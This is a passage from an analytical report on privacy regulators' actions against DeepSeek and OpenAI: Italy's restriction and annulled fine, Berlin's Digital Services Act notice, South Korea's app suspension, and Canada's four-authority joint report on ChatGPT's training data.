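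The Italian restriction was still in force in March 2026, when the Cross-Border Data Forum described DeepSeek as effectively excluded from the Italian market. The order concerns the chatbot service and its users' data. DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, so other companies can run the models on their own servers without sending data to China.

DeepSeek cooperated more with another Italian regulator. In June 2025 the country's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened a case because DeepSeek had not warned users clearly enough that its chatbot can make up facts. The authority announced in January 2026 that it had closed the case after the companies gave binding commitments to improve their warnings. The competition authority demanded much less than the privacy authority, since the companies could comply by changing what they told users, without moving any data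 out of China.

### Berlin's notice to Apple and Google

Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, took a different approach. In May 2025 she asked DeepSeek to remove its app from German app stores, stop sending users' data to China, or meet the legal conditions for doing so. DeepSeek did none of these. On 27 June she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, after coordinating with the authorities of three other German states.

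She relied on Article 46 of the GDPR, which requires appropriate safeguards for data transfers to countries without an EU decision recognising their protection. She concluded that DeepSeek had not shown that German users' data was protected in China to a standard equivalent to the EU's. She said that Chinese authorities have far-reaching access to data held by Chinese companies, and that users lack the enforceable rights and effective legal remedies in China that they have in the EU.

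A notice under Article 16 requires a platform to examine the reported content and decide what to do about it, but does not order the platform to remove anything. Apple and Google therefore had to decide for themselves whether the app was illegal. The advantage for Kamp was that both companies have European establishments and a great deal to lose in Europe, whereas a German order against a company in Hangzhou is hard to enforce. But the privacy regulator's finding took effect only if Apple and Google acted on it.

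### Investigations without a lead authority

Inquiries elsewhere in Europe were slower. The Irish and French authorities announced at the end of January 2025 that they were questioning DeepSeek, but neither had a special role in the case. *Establish, Then Escape?* (Christakis and Monga, 2026), a legal analysis of the Rome judgment on OpenAI, reports that about a dozen European authorities were investigating DeepSeek in parallel in June 2026.

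The same analysis describes how all these investigations could fail at once. Suppose DeepSeek opened an office in an EEA country and had it recognised as its establishment a month before one of the authorities issued a fine. Under the Rome court's reasoning, that authority and all the others with pending investigations would lose their cases. Christakis and Monga doubt that the new lead authority could punish breaches that had ended in other countries before the office existed.

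This case is hypothetical, and the Rome ruling is a first-instance judgment that does not bind courts elsewhere. DeepSeek would also have to open a genuine establishment, which would give regulators a company in Europe to enforce against. That might make it easier than it is now to act on breaches that continued after the move. The risk mainly concerns earlier conduct, and each authority can reduce it by deciding before the company moves.

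### South Korea's suspension and return of the app

South Korea reached a result in less than three months. DeepSeek launched its app there in mid-January 2025, and the Personal Information Protection Commission, the national privacy authority, sent it questions on 31 January. DeepSeek appointed a local representative and acknowledged that it had paid too little attention to Korean law. On 15 February, DeepSeek suspended new downloads on the commission's recommendation, though existing users could keep using the app.

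On 24 April, the commission reported that DeepSeek had transferred users' personal data to companies in China and the United States without their consent and without disclosing the transfers in its privacy policy. DeepSeek had also sent users' prompts to Volcano Engine, a cloud company affiliated with TikTok's owner, ByteDance. DeepSeek said it had used the service to improve security and the user interface, and it had stopped sending the prompts on 10 April. The commission recommended that DeepSeek have the transferred prompts deleted and establish a legal basis for its transfers abroad. DeepSeek revised its policy, and downloads resumed on 28 April.

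The Korean commission and the Berlin commissioner both objected to how DeepSeek sent data to China, but their remedies differed. One reason is that DeepSeek negotiated with the Korean commission, whereas it had told the Italian authority that European law did not apply and did not make the changes the Berlin commissioner requested. The laws also differ. Korean law allows a company to send data abroad with users' consent, or on certain other grounds if it discloses the transfer, so DeepSeek could fix much of the problem by rewriting its privacy policy and changing its practices. Under the GDPR, a company that routinely sends data to China must show that the data has equivalent protection there. A clearer privacy policy would not meet that requirement, because Chinese authorities could still demand access to the data.

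## Italy's fine on OpenAI and its annulment

Italy's privacy authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, began investigating ChatGPT in March 2023 and later fined OpenAI €15 million. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. The court held that the case had passed to Ireland before the authority decided it, and did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law.

### The leak of March 2023 and the ban

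On 20 March 2023, a bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI confirmed that strangers might also have seen some paying subscribers' names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of their credit cards. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the company found the fault in an open-source library and fixed it the same day. It then emailed everyone who might be affected, including 440 people in Italy.

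The Italian authority learned of the leak from the press and opened an investigation, which soon covered much more. On 30 March its president issued an emergency order temporarily barring OpenAI from using the data of people in Italy. He was concerned that OpenAI had not properly informed people about its use of their data, that it had no legal basis for training on it, that ChatGPT gave false information about people, and that nothing stopped children under 13 from signing up. OpenAI responded by suspending access from Italy (PPC Land, *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close*, 2026).

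OpenAI's managers met the authority's board by video on 5 April. Six days later the board agreed to suspend the ban if OpenAI completed, by 30 April, the first seven of the nine measures listed in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had done so, and ChatGPT returned to Italy.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI published an explanation of how it uses personal data for training and linked to it so people could read it before signing up. It added a form for people in Europe to object to the training or ask for deletion, and another for users to keep their conversations out of training. New users had to enter their date of birth. OpenAI refused accounts to anyone under 13 and required those aged 13 to 17 to confirm that a parent had agreed.

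The authority had also told OpenAI to stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and to choose either consent or legitimate interests. OpenAI chose legitimate interests.

Progress on false statements about people was more limited. The authority wanted people to be able to have these statements corrected, or their data deleted if correction was technically impossible. OpenAI replied in April that it was still researching correction and would accept requests in the meantime. In November it said that it corrected errors where it could, for example by further training, and otherwise kept the person's details out of ChatGPT's answers.

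The eighth measure was a stricter age check. In September 2023 OpenAI chose the company Yoti to verify the ages of users in Italy. Under the final version of the plan, users could have software estimate their age from a selfie, scan an identity document, or use a credit card. Yoti would give OpenAI only the result and a session number.

The two sides never agreed on the ninth measure, an information campaign. The authority wanted OpenAI to tell Italians, through radio, television, newspapers and the internet, that it had probably collected their data and that they could have it deleted. The authority also had to approve the content. On 15 May, OpenAI pointed to a newspaper interview with its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and to notices in two newspapers. The authority objected that it had approved none of this. OpenAI then offered to arrange television and radio messages, but the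 authority doubted that they would reach enough people.

Even so, the Cross-Border Data Forum article on European enforcement credits the ban with getting OpenAI to change a product used by hundreds of millions of people, within weeks and without a fine. The Rome judgment annulled only the later decision, not the 2023 orders.

### Five violations

On 26 January 2024 the authority sent OpenAI formal charges. Garante Privacy (2024) announced them three days later and said it would take the work of the EDPB's taskforce into account. Except for the one about the campaign, the charges concerned OpenAI's conduct up to 30 March 2023, the day of the ban. In its final decision, the authority found five violations, which the Tribunale di Roma (2026) lists at the start of its judgment.

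First, OpenAI had not reported the leak to the Italian authority. The GDPR requires a company to notify the competent authority within 72 hours unless the leak is unlikely to put people at risk. OpenAI had notified Ireland's authority on 23 March 2023, the day before it incorporated its Irish subsidiary. It said it had assumed in good faith that the Irish authority would inform the others. The Italian authority replied that notifying Ireland was not enough because OpenAI had no establishment in the EU at the time.

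The second violation concerned the legal basis for training. The authority objected that OpenAI could not prove it had chosen any legal basis before it started. The earliest relevant document was a draft of 24 February 2023, almost three months after ChatGPT's launch. The authority did not rule out legitimate interests as a basis for training a language model, and in April 2023 it had itself offered OpenAI that basis for users' data.

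OpenAI replied that the GDPR had not applied to it before ChatGPT's launch, because it had no office in the EU and offered no services there. It made a similar argument in Canada. But by its own account, it began documenting its legitimate interests on 11 January 2023, six weeks after the launch. A court could have upheld this part of the decision without ruling on whether OpenAI's interest in training outweighed the rights of the people whose data it had scraped, a question the taskforce had left open.

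The authority's third finding was that OpenAI had not properly informed people. Its privacy policy was available only in English, and OpenAI did not show it to users during sign-up before they entered their data. The policy did not address people whose data OpenAI had scraped, and it explained only in general terms that OpenAI might use users' data to "improve" its services or "conduct research". OpenAI answered that it had published more than 170 posts, papers and other items about its work since 2016, and that a pop-up window warned users that its trainers might review their conversations. The pop-up is a reasonable defence for users, but someone whose posts on a patients' forum had been scraped probably would not have found OpenAI's technical papers.

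The fourth violation was the lack of age checks. OpenAI's terms required users to be at least 13 and to have a parent's permission if they were under 18, but the company did not check anyone's age at sign-up. OpenAI argued that neither Italian law nor the GDPR requires an age-verification system. The authority thought the lack of a common European standard did not excuse a company from making a reasonable effort to protect children.

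Fifth, OpenAI had not carried out the information campaign ordered in April 2023.

False statements by ChatGPT had been among the reasons for the ban, but inaccuracy is not among these five violations.

### Ireland's recognition of OpenAI and the fine

On 15 February 2024, 20 days after the charges, Ireland's authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's establishment in the EEA. The Italian authority continued its own case and heard OpenAI in April. It sent Ireland's authority the documents on infringements it considered ongoing and kept those on infringements it considered complete.

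Italy's data protection authority, the Garante Privacy, adopted its decision on 2 November 2024 and announced it on 20 December. It fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered the company to run a six-month information campaign in the main Italian media, with content approved by the authority. This was the first time the authority had used its power to order such a campaign.

The law firm Portolano Cavallo says in its *ChatGPT* note on the decision that the fine took account of OpenAI's cooperation. The Cross-Border Data Forum article nevertheless questions whether the fine was proportionate, since Italy had fined Clearview only a little more, €20 million, for collecting images of faces on a vast scale.

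OpenAI challenged the decision in the civil court in Rome. On 21 March 2025, the court declared that the appeal had automatically suspended the campaign. It also suspended the fine, on condition that OpenAI provide a bank or insurance guarantee for the full €15 million, which it did in May. A single judge, Damiana Colla, annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 and released the guarantee. The full reasons became public on 28 May.

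OpenAI raised ten grounds of appeal. The first was that the authority had lost its competence when OpenAI gained an Irish establishment. The second, in the alternative, was that even on the authority's own description the violations were continuing, so the Irish regulator was competent to handle them. The others concerned the date from which the GDPR applied to OpenAI, each of the five violations, the amount of the fine and the new campaign. The judge accepted the first ground and therefore did not decide the other nine.

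### The EDPB's rule on a change of lead authority

The GDPR gives cross-border cases to the lead authority, but has no rule for a company that opens its first European establishment while another authority is investigating it. In 2019 the French and Swedish authorities asked the EDPB when an authority's competence becomes fixed. They suggested several moments, from the receipt of a complaint to the final decision.

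The EDPB's *Opinion 8/2019 on the competence of a supervisory authority* (2019) adopts the last of these. If a company opens its first European establishment before an authority has made its final decision, "every pending proceeding" moves to the country of that establishment.

The EDPB reasoned that the date of a final decision is easy to determine, and that using it reduces the risk that two authorities will both claim a case or that neither will. It added that the new lead authority can enforce its decision more easily because the company has an establishment on its territory. To discourage companies from shopping for a lenient regulator, the EDPB said that a company must prove its establishment is real and lasting. The first authority's earlier actions remain valid, and the new lead authority can use the evidence from them.

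The dispute in Rome largely concerned paragraph 16, in which the EDPB wrote that the questions before it "mainly relate to infringements of a continuing or continuous nature". A continuing infringement is one act or omission that lasts for some time, while a continuous infringement consists of several similar acts over a period. The EDPB explained that the company's establishment can normally change during an infringement only if the infringement lasts for some time.

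The Italian authority inferred that the rule covers only these two kinds of infringement. Italy could therefore still penalise any violation that OpenAI had completed before 15 February 2024, because there was no lead authority at the time. The authority relied on *tempus regit actum*, the principle that the law in force at the time of an act governs it. OpenAI invoked the same principle but argued that the relevant act was the authority's decision, which the rules gave to Ireland by November 2024.

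### Why the court rejected the distinction

The judge found no legal basis for dividing cases by the type of infringement. She read "mainly" to mean that a change of establishment most often affects long-lasting infringements but can also affect completed ones. On this reading, it matters only whether an authority has already reached its final decision, and Italy had not done so by February 2024.

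She also considered the distinction unworkable. A court must establish who is competent before it examines the merits, but it would have to examine the merits to decide whether an infringement had ended. Authorities could disagree on whether it had, and a single case could be split between two countries, as this one was.

This is her strongest argument, and the legal-basis violation illustrates it. The authority treated OpenAI's failure to choose a legal basis as completed because it assessed the situation up to 30 March 2023. One could equally describe it as an omission that began when OpenAI first collected the data and lasted until the company could justify using it. The failure to report the leak is simpler, because the deadline was 72 hours.

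The judge's reading of paragraph 16 is less well supported. The word "mainly" shows that the EDPB did not expressly exclude completed infringements, but the explanation after it suggests the Board was hardly thinking about them. The ChatGPT taskforce's 2024 footnote also mentioned only continuing and continuous infringements. The judge acknowledged that the opinion is not a primary source of EU law, but treated it as an authoritative guide for courts and regulators.

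She rejected the argument from *tempus regit actum* because the law had stayed the same throughout the case and only the facts had changed, when OpenAI acquired an establishment. She also noted that other authorities investigating OpenAI had sent their files to Ireland. That shows how they understood the rule, although some may also have been glad to hand over a difficult case.

The judge then considered whether an exception allowed Italy to keep the case:

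- An authority can keep a purely local case, but ChatGPT affected people across Europe.
- It can take provisional measures when it urgently needs to protect people. The judge did not consider that this applied to the 2024 decision.
- It can act if the lead authority decides not to handle the case. She found that this had not happened either.

The judge also cited two rulings of Italy's highest court, the Corte di Cassazione, which had made the authority's power to impose penalties depend on the presence of a company or a stable organisation in Italy. OpenAI had neither. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), an Italian law firm's analysis, concludes that the judgment follows a consistent line of cases. But these rulings cannot mean that the authority always needs a company to be present in Italy before it can act, because the judge also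 held that it had lawfully opened its formal proceeding in January 2024, when OpenAI had no recognised establishment in the EEA.

### A possible gap in competence

The court ruled that Italy could not decide the case, but it did not settle whether Ireland can. Theodore Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, and Giulio Monga, an Italian data protection lawyer, argue in *Establish, Then Escape?* that perhaps no authority now has jurisdiction over what OpenAI did during ChatGPT's launch.

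Christakis and Monga argue that a lead authority's power comes from the company's establishment in its country. The violations that Italy treated as complete took place before OpenAI had a recognised establishment anywhere in the EEA. Ireland therefore had no special connection to them at the time, and Christakis and Monga doubt that it acquired one later. In their view, excluding the Garante does not give any other authority the power to act. The reasoning that excludes the Garante would also exclude every other national authority whose residents the launch affected.

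Their best example is the unreported leak. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) points out that the deadline for reporting it passed before the Irish subsidiary existed. If Ireland has no power over that omission and Italy has lost its own, neither authority can penalize OpenAI for it.

The reply based on legal certainty is that the judgment changes who decides the case but not OpenAI's duties. The GDPR applied to the company's service in Europe before it had an Irish office, and the EDPB's opinion does not cancel liability for that period. The opinion transfers "every pending proceeding" to the new lead authority. If a company from outside the EEA opens its first office there during a case, the case must have begun with conduct from before the office existed. It would be odd to send Ireland the file and the evidence without the power to decide on that conduct.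 A fixed date also prevents two authorities from punishing the company for parts of the same conduct while disagreeing about when each part ended.

ADVANT Nctm accordingly expects Ireland to take up all five matters. Italy would still have a say through the GDPR's cooperation procedure.

Christakis and Monga can answer that a transfer makes sense without giving Ireland power over completed infringements, because it would still cover those that continued after the Irish establishment existed, which the EDPB chiefly had in mind. Neither side has a decisive argument based on the text of the opinion alone. The legal-certainty reading better explains "every pending proceeding" and avoids the absurd result that opening an office erases past violations. However, the judge annulled the Italian decision without adopting that conclusion about Ireland's powers or ordering a transfer.

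Christakis and Monga suggest that the EU's Court of Justice may have to settle the matter. Ireland's authority could also test it by issuing a decision on the launch period, and OpenAI could then challenge that decision.

PPC Land describes the ruling as a playbook that would let foreign AI companies choose their regulator after seeing how several react. OpenAI's case does not prove that it planned this. The company told the Italian authority that it had been preparing its Irish subsidiary before the leak, and the court made no finding about its motives. The requirement of a real and lasting establishment would stop a company from using an empty office, but not from actually moving to Dublin at a convenient time.

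### After the annulment

Immediately after the ruling, the Italian authority said it could not decide whether to appeal until it had the court's reasons. In June, an appeal to the Corte di Cassazione was still possible. By late November 2026 there was no public sign of one. The case history in *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026), from the digital regulation database Digital Policy Alert, ends with the annulment, though the database may not record every court filing. The web page for Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) contains only a notice that the authority has "temporarily removed" the decision because of the judgment.

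No Irish decision on the five violations has become public either. A few days before the Rome judgment in March 2026, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million privacy fine on Amazon but largely upheld the violations and left the regulator to reassess the penalty. The Rome court upheld none of the violations, so any authority that investigated OpenAI's launch would have to establish them again, although it could use Italy's evidence.

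The Italian authority has since fined another American AI company, Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI. The fine was €158,000 over the company's handling of personal data, according to Multiplayer.it's *Il Garante della Privacy multa Character.AI per violazioni nella protezione dei dati*.

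## Canada's joint report on ChatGPT: one set of facts, four conclusions

On 6 May 2026, seven weeks after the Rome judgment, Canada's federal, Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta privacy authorities published a joint report that did decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. Each applied its own statute, and all four found that OpenAI had trained the models behind the early ChatGPT unlawfully. They disagreed on whether the company had since done enough to put this right.

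### An investigation without access to OpenAI's systems

The authorities examined only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. According to the joint report, investigators interviewed OpenAI employees in San Francisco, online and at the federal office in Gatineau, Quebec. Between November 2023 and May 2024 they also tested ChatGPT as ordinary users by opening accounts, exporting data and asking about people.

OpenAI refused to let the investigators examine its systems, citing security, confidentiality and operational concerns, so they had to infer what the training data contained. Because OpenAI confirmed that it had not screened out social media or websites aimed at children, they concluded that the data must have included medical details, political opinions and information about children. That inference is hard to dispute. Their assessment of OpenAI's newer safeguards had weaker support, because it relied only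 on the company's descriptions and test results.

The authorities then sent OpenAI a preliminary report with recommendations. OpenAI replied that it already complied with the law in most respects, and described safeguards that it had applied only to later models. It agreed to further measures over several meetings. The findings of unlawful conduct therefore concern two models that OpenAI has since retired, while the conclusions about whether it has solved the problem depend largely on newer models that the authorities did not test.

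OpenAI also disputed the authorities' jurisdiction over its conduct before ChatGPT's launch, and argued that British Columbia's authority had no jurisdiction at all. Federal law applies to a foreign company with a "real and substantial connection" to Canada, and OpenAI had paying subscribers there and applied its terms of service to them. In a footnote to British Columbia's edition of the joint report, the four authorities noted that an Ontario court had reasoned similarly in 2025, in a case that the *Toronto Star*'s publisher brought against OpenAI. OpenAI also argued that privacy law does not cover answers that people generate for personal or domestic use. The authorities replied that this exemption protects individuals, not a company running a commercial service.

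### Findings on the seven issues

All four authorities accepted that building a chatbot is a legitimate purpose, but found that OpenAI had collected far more personal information from the web than it needed. OpenAI said that no less intrusive method could have produced equally capable models. The authorities cited a filter OpenAI built later, which masks personal details before training, as proof that a less intrusive method would have been available at comparable cost. This argument is weak, because a tool that exists now may not have been feasible in 2022. However, OpenAI could have left out children's websites without new technology. The authorities had no such objection to OpenAI's use of a small share of users' chats, because it had separated them from accounts and removed some identifying details.

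OpenAI had not obtained valid consent for scraping. The federal, British Columbia and Alberta authorities also found that it needed users' express consent to train on their chats. OpenAI reported that a negligible number of Canadian users had opted out by October 2023. But until April 2024, anyone who opted out through the account settings also lost their chat history, which the authorities called a deceptive design.

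**Openness.** OpenAI told the public that it trained on publicly available information, licensed data, and text from users and trainers. Readers would not necessarily realise that this included their old posts on a discussion forum. OpenAI did not publish its privacy policy in French until May 2024.

**Accuracy.** OpenAI's general tests suggested that between 20 and 50 per cent of answers were wrong, depending on the model and subject. OpenAI had never measured how often ChatGPT was wrong about people. In one of the investigators' tests, ChatGPT wrongly linked an academic to a research project and repeated the claim when asked to confirm it. The authorities, who did not demand perfect accuracy, objected that OpenAI had not given users enough information to judge whether an answer was reliable enough for their purpose.

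**Access, correction and deletion.** Users could download their account data, but some of it came in files that most people could not read. For training data, OpenAI would act only if it could link the information to the person making the request, for example through an email address. If the person had a common name, OpenAI would confirm only that the name appeared in the data.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT without a final policy on how long to keep personal data. It kept chats selected for training for up to three years, and raw scraped pages for "as long as necessary" to train further models. Those pages could include posts that their authors had since deleted.

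On accountability, the authorities concluded that OpenAI had released ChatGPT despite known risks. They quoted an OpenAI co-founder who had said that factual accuracy was the company's biggest concern before the launch. The company went ahead because its limited tests suggested that ChatGPT was somewhat more factual than other models.

| Issue | Federal | British Columbia | Alberta | Quebec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
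| Purpose and scale of collection | Breach, conditionally resolved | Breach | Breach | Breach, conditionally resolved |
| Consent and notice | Breach, conditionally resolved | Breach, unresolved | Breach, unresolved | Breach, unresolved |
| Openness | Breach, conditionally resolved | Breach | Breach | No finding |
| Accuracy | Breach, conditionally resolved | Breach in some uses only | Breach | No finding |
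| Access, correction and deletion | Breach, conditionally resolved | Breach | Breach | Breach, conditionally resolved |
| Retention | Breach, conditionally resolved | Breach | Breach | Breach, unresolved |
| Accountability | Breach, conditionally resolved | Breach | Breach | Breach, conditionally resolved |

British Columbia and Alberta gave a separate outcome only for consent, but they treated the whole complaint as unresolved. British Columbia's accuracy rule covers only information that an organisation is likely to use in a decision affecting the person or disclose to another organisation. The province's commissioner therefore found a breach only where someone had used ChatGPT's answers in one of these ways. Quebec's accuracy rule applies only to decisions about a person, and its authority had no evidence that ChatGPT had used inaccurate information to make such a decision.

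The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder* on the case lists only consent as unresolved in Quebec, but the full joint report also lists retention.

### Implied consent under federal law

The federal statute, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), requires express or implied consent unless a specific exception applies. Under guidelines that the federal, Alberta and British Columbia authorities share, a company generally needs express consent if the information is sensitive, if people would not reasonably expect the use, or if a meaningful risk of significant harm remains.

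OpenAI argued that it had implied consent to train on public web pages. It cited the benefits of AI, its need for large amounts of text, the impossibility of contacting everyone concerned, its public notices and its safeguards. It also said the balance of interests favoured letting people opt out.

The three authorities rejected this for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 because the data included sensitive information and people could not have expected anyone to use it for a technology that most of them had never heard of. Some people had posted the text themselves years or decades earlier, and others were the subject of text that a friend or stranger had written. OpenAI cited the Alberta court's ruling on Clearview, which held that people who post publicly expect search engines to index their posts. The authorities answered that people had many years to get used to search engines.

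The federal commissioner's office then considered whether OpenAI could rely on implied consent for its later models, and decided that it could, for the following reasons:

- The new filter removes much of the sensitive information. On a public benchmark, OpenAI reported that it caught 98 to 99 per cent of personal details and wrongly flagged 3 to 6 per cent of the text it checked.
- OpenAI trains its models to refuse to reveal private information.
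- The public now knows much more about chatbots, and OpenAI had promised to explain its training more clearly. People are therefore more likely to expect companies to train on public text.
- OpenAI had retired GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025, so ChatGPT no longer ran on models trained without these safeguards.

The filter's results are relevant to how sensitive the remaining data is. But OpenAI trains on trillions of words, so even a filter that misses only 1 or 2 per cent of personal details could leave a great many in the data.

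The argument about expectations is less convincing. If someone writing a post in 2012 could not have expected OpenAI to use it for GPT-4, the growing fame of chatbots since then does not change that. The federal office acknowledged that future training data would probably still include some old posts and some information that people had not posted themselves, but accepted this because it expected the amount to be small and the risk to be much lower.

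### The requirements in British Columbia and Alberta

British Columbia's statute uses the term "implicit consent" rather than "implied consent". Under section 8, a person gives implicit consent if the purpose "would be considered to be obvious to a reasonable person" and they voluntarily provided the information "to the organization for that purpose".

A company can also rely on notice. It has to tell people, in a form they can understand, what it intends to do and give them a reasonable chance to decline. It can then go ahead if they don't decline and the use is reasonable given how sensitive the information is. A third route covers insurance, pensions and similar plans.

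Alberta's section 8 similarly treats people as consenting if they voluntarily provide information "to the organization for that purpose" and it is reasonable that someone would do so. It also has a notice procedure.

Scraping does not fit any of these routes. People who post on a forum give their information to the forum and its readers. OpenAI had not shown that they provided it to OpenAI for training, or that the company had notified them and given them a chance to refuse. The two commissioners stressed that neither changing public attitudes nor better safeguards can replace these steps. The filter cannot substitute for consent to the collection, because OpenAI gathers and stores the raw pages before it masks anything.

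According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's summary, the two provinces concluded that OpenAI "has not obtained, and cannot obtain, consent" for the scraped data behind its models. Elsewhere in the joint report, however, both provincial commissioners decline to decide whether later models meet the consent rules. They probably meant that no one can obtain consent by scraping as OpenAI did, but that a future method could meet section 8. Under Alberta's law, for example, someone who consents to one organisation passing their information to another for a particular purpose also consents to the second organisation collecting it. A forum could therefore ask its members for permission to give OpenAI their posts for training, though this would not cover what members write about other people.

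The federal office's acceptance of implied consent does not override the provincial rules. The federal government has recognised the two provincial laws as "substantially similar" to PIPEDA, so they generally apply instead of PIPEDA to how companies handle personal information within those provinces.

### Quebec's duty to inform

Quebec's statute gives more weight to what a company tells people when it collects their data. Under section 8, the company must explain in simple and clear language why and how it collects the information, and tell people they have the right to access it, correct it and withdraw consent. Anyone who provides their information after receiving this explanation consents to its use for the stated purposes.

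A company that deals directly with its users can tell them how it uses their data. Quebec's authority first thought OpenAI had not told users clearly enough that it trained on their chats. After OpenAI supplied more evidence about its notices, the authority accepted them for people who had an account or had downloaded the app. It still found a breach for people using the free web version without an account, because they saw the notice only after sending their first message.

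Scraping is usually different, because the company obtains the data from a website rather than from the person concerned. The website generally needs the person's consent to pass the data on, and that consent must be express for sensitive information. Quebec's authority did not rule out that a website's terms could inform people well enough for them to consent. It also thought that a reasonable, well-informed person knows that others may use what they publish for legitimate purposes. But OpenAI had not documented what people knew or had agreed to on the sites it scraped. OpenAI argued that it could assume people had permission to post about others, but the authority said the company should not collect such posts if in doubt.

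OpenAI also invoked an exception for journalistic, historical or genealogical material that serves to inform the public. The authority accepted that some licensed news articles might qualify, but it rejected the idea that training a chatbot is itself journalism, because a language model produces text from statistical patterns, without editorial judgement or a journalist's care for accuracy.

### Privacy by default and retention in Quebec

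ChatGPT had a setting called "Improve the model for everyone", which allowed OpenAI to train on a user's chats and was on by default. Since 22 September 2023, section 9.1 of Quebec's statute has required companies that offer the public a technological product with privacy settings to provide "the highest level of confidentiality by default".

OpenAI argued that confidentiality concerns who else can see the data, not how a company uses it internally, and that users had actively accepted its terms by clicking "continue". The authority answered that the rule protects personal information from collection through to disposal, and that a model can in any case reveal something from one user's chats to another. It also said that clicking "continue" only lets people choose whether to use ChatGPT, whereas the legislature wanted them to choose whether to allow more intrusive settings. The authority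 recommended that OpenAI switch the option off by default, but OpenAI's published commitments do not include this.

The disagreement on retention concerned old training data. OpenAI had told the authorities that it locks away datasets it no longer needs for training and keeps them as a "historical benchmark for scientific integrity", for example to show that past research was valid. The federal office accepted this for lawfully collected data, provided that OpenAI keeps the datasets out of model development, respects people's rights over them and regularly reviews whether it still needs them. Quebec's authority objected that OpenAI had not told users about this purpose when it collected their data. Section 23 requires a company to destroy or anonymise personal information once it has fulfilled the purposes it collected the information for. The authority therefore recommended that OpenAI either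 tell users specifically about this purpose or destroy or anonymise the data.

### One forum post under four laws

Suppose that in 2021 OpenAI scraped the patients' forum post about the woman's epilepsy and her brother, and trained GPT-3.5 on it.

Under federal law, OpenAI needed express consent because the post contains health information and the woman could not have expected this use. If OpenAI now trains a new model on the same post, its filter should mask her name and the model should refuse to discuss her health. With these protections, the federal office would probably accept implied consent, even though neither she nor her brother has done anything new.

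**British Columbia.** The woman gave her information to the forum for other patients to read. She did not provide it to OpenAI for training, and OpenAI sent her no notice. Her brother did not provide any information to anyone. Masking the names before training the new model would not fix this, because OpenAI has already collected the post.

The result in Alberta is the same, for similar reasons. The province's exception for publicly available information does not help OpenAI either, because it applies only when it is reasonable to assume that the person concerned provided the information. No one could reasonably assume this about the brother. The Clearview ruling on freedom of expression in Alberta makes the law less settled there than in British Columbia.

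In Quebec, the outcome depends on what the forum told its members. If the woman had expressly agreed that other companies could collect her posts to train AI, OpenAI might have valid consent for what she wrote about herself, but it would have to be able to document that consent. Her brother would have to agree separately. If she were 13, a parent or guardian would normally have to consent for her.

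This example assumes that each law applies to the whole transaction. In practice, which law applies depends on where the people concerned live and where the company's activity takes place. A single scraped dataset contains posts from people in all of these provinces.

### OpenAI's measures and promises

Besides the filter and the retention rules, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT can now search the web and link to its sources, which helps users check an answer. It can also block a single false or private detail about a public figure without blocking everything about them.

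OpenAI also published tests of how accurate its models are about people. On one set of questions, which it designed to provoke false answers, models without web access were right 41 per cent of the time on average. For GPT-5-Thinking, a later model, it reported error rates in short biographies of 1 per cent with web access and 3.7 per cent without. The two tests measure different things, so comparing them overstates the progress. But OpenAI also reported that GPT-5-Thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as an earlier model, o3, on the same benchmarks.

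The company continued to disagree with the findings. It nevertheless promised the following:

- **On publication, 6 May 2026:** a Canadian blog post, in English and French, about its training data, its use of chats and the limits of ChatGPT's accuracy.
- **By 6 August 2026:** a fuller explanation of its data sources, and a warning to people without an account, before their first message, that it may train on their chats.
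- **By 6 November 2026:** data exports that are easier to read, with instructions for challenging them; a report on its controls over retired datasets; and a test of whether its models can refuse to give the names and birth dates of public figures' children and other relatives who are minors.
- **Until it has met all of these commitments:** quarterly reports, with evidence, to all four authorities.

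These promises are considerably narrower than the authorities' first recommendations. In their preliminary report, the authorities asked OpenAI to stop collecting training data from sources with a lot of personal information, such as social media and discussion forums. They also asked the company to make existing models "untrain" data collected without consent, or show why this was impossible, and to train future models only on personal information for which it had valid consent. The federal office decided that the filter and the other measures met the intent of these recommendations, so it does not require OpenAI to stop scraping forums.

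All the fixed deadlines have passed, but as of early December 2026, neither OpenAI nor the authorities appear to have announced whether OpenAI met them. The quarterly reports go to the authorities, who have not promised to publish them. In the joint report, the three provincial authorities chose recommendations and monitoring over binding orders. Quebec's authority said it would consider OpenAI's progress when deciding whether to investigate further or issue orders.

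OpenAI has been less cooperative in a separate investigation by British Columbia's office. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that the company has asked the province's Supreme Court to review an order to produce documents related to a mass shooting. The dispute is not evidence of whether OpenAI kept its promises on ChatGPT, but it shows that the company is willing to go to court against one of the regulators behind the joint report.

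### Different statutes, or a generous reading?

At the news conference on the joint report, the federal commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, explained that each office investigated compliance with its own legislation, "and therefore the conclusions vary" (Dufresne, 2026, *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada regarding a joint investigation*).

Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, gave a more critical account the same day. She agrees that the statutes differ and that the wording in British Columbia and Alberta gave the commissioners there less flexibility. But she thinks the federal office stretched implied consent into a substitute for a legitimate interests basis, which PIPEDA does not contain. She writes that implied consent is often a convenient fiction, and that it "moves closer to fantasy" in this case.

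The different statutes explain why the two provinces refused to accept OpenAI's scraping, but not why the federal office accepted it. Under British Columbia's section 8, the federal office could not have accepted the scraping, because better safeguards do not satisfy any of that section's conditions. But British Columbia's commissioner could have accepted or rejected it under PIPEDA, which allows implied consent but does not require a regulator to find it here. The federal office had itself just explained why people who posted years ago could not have expected this use.

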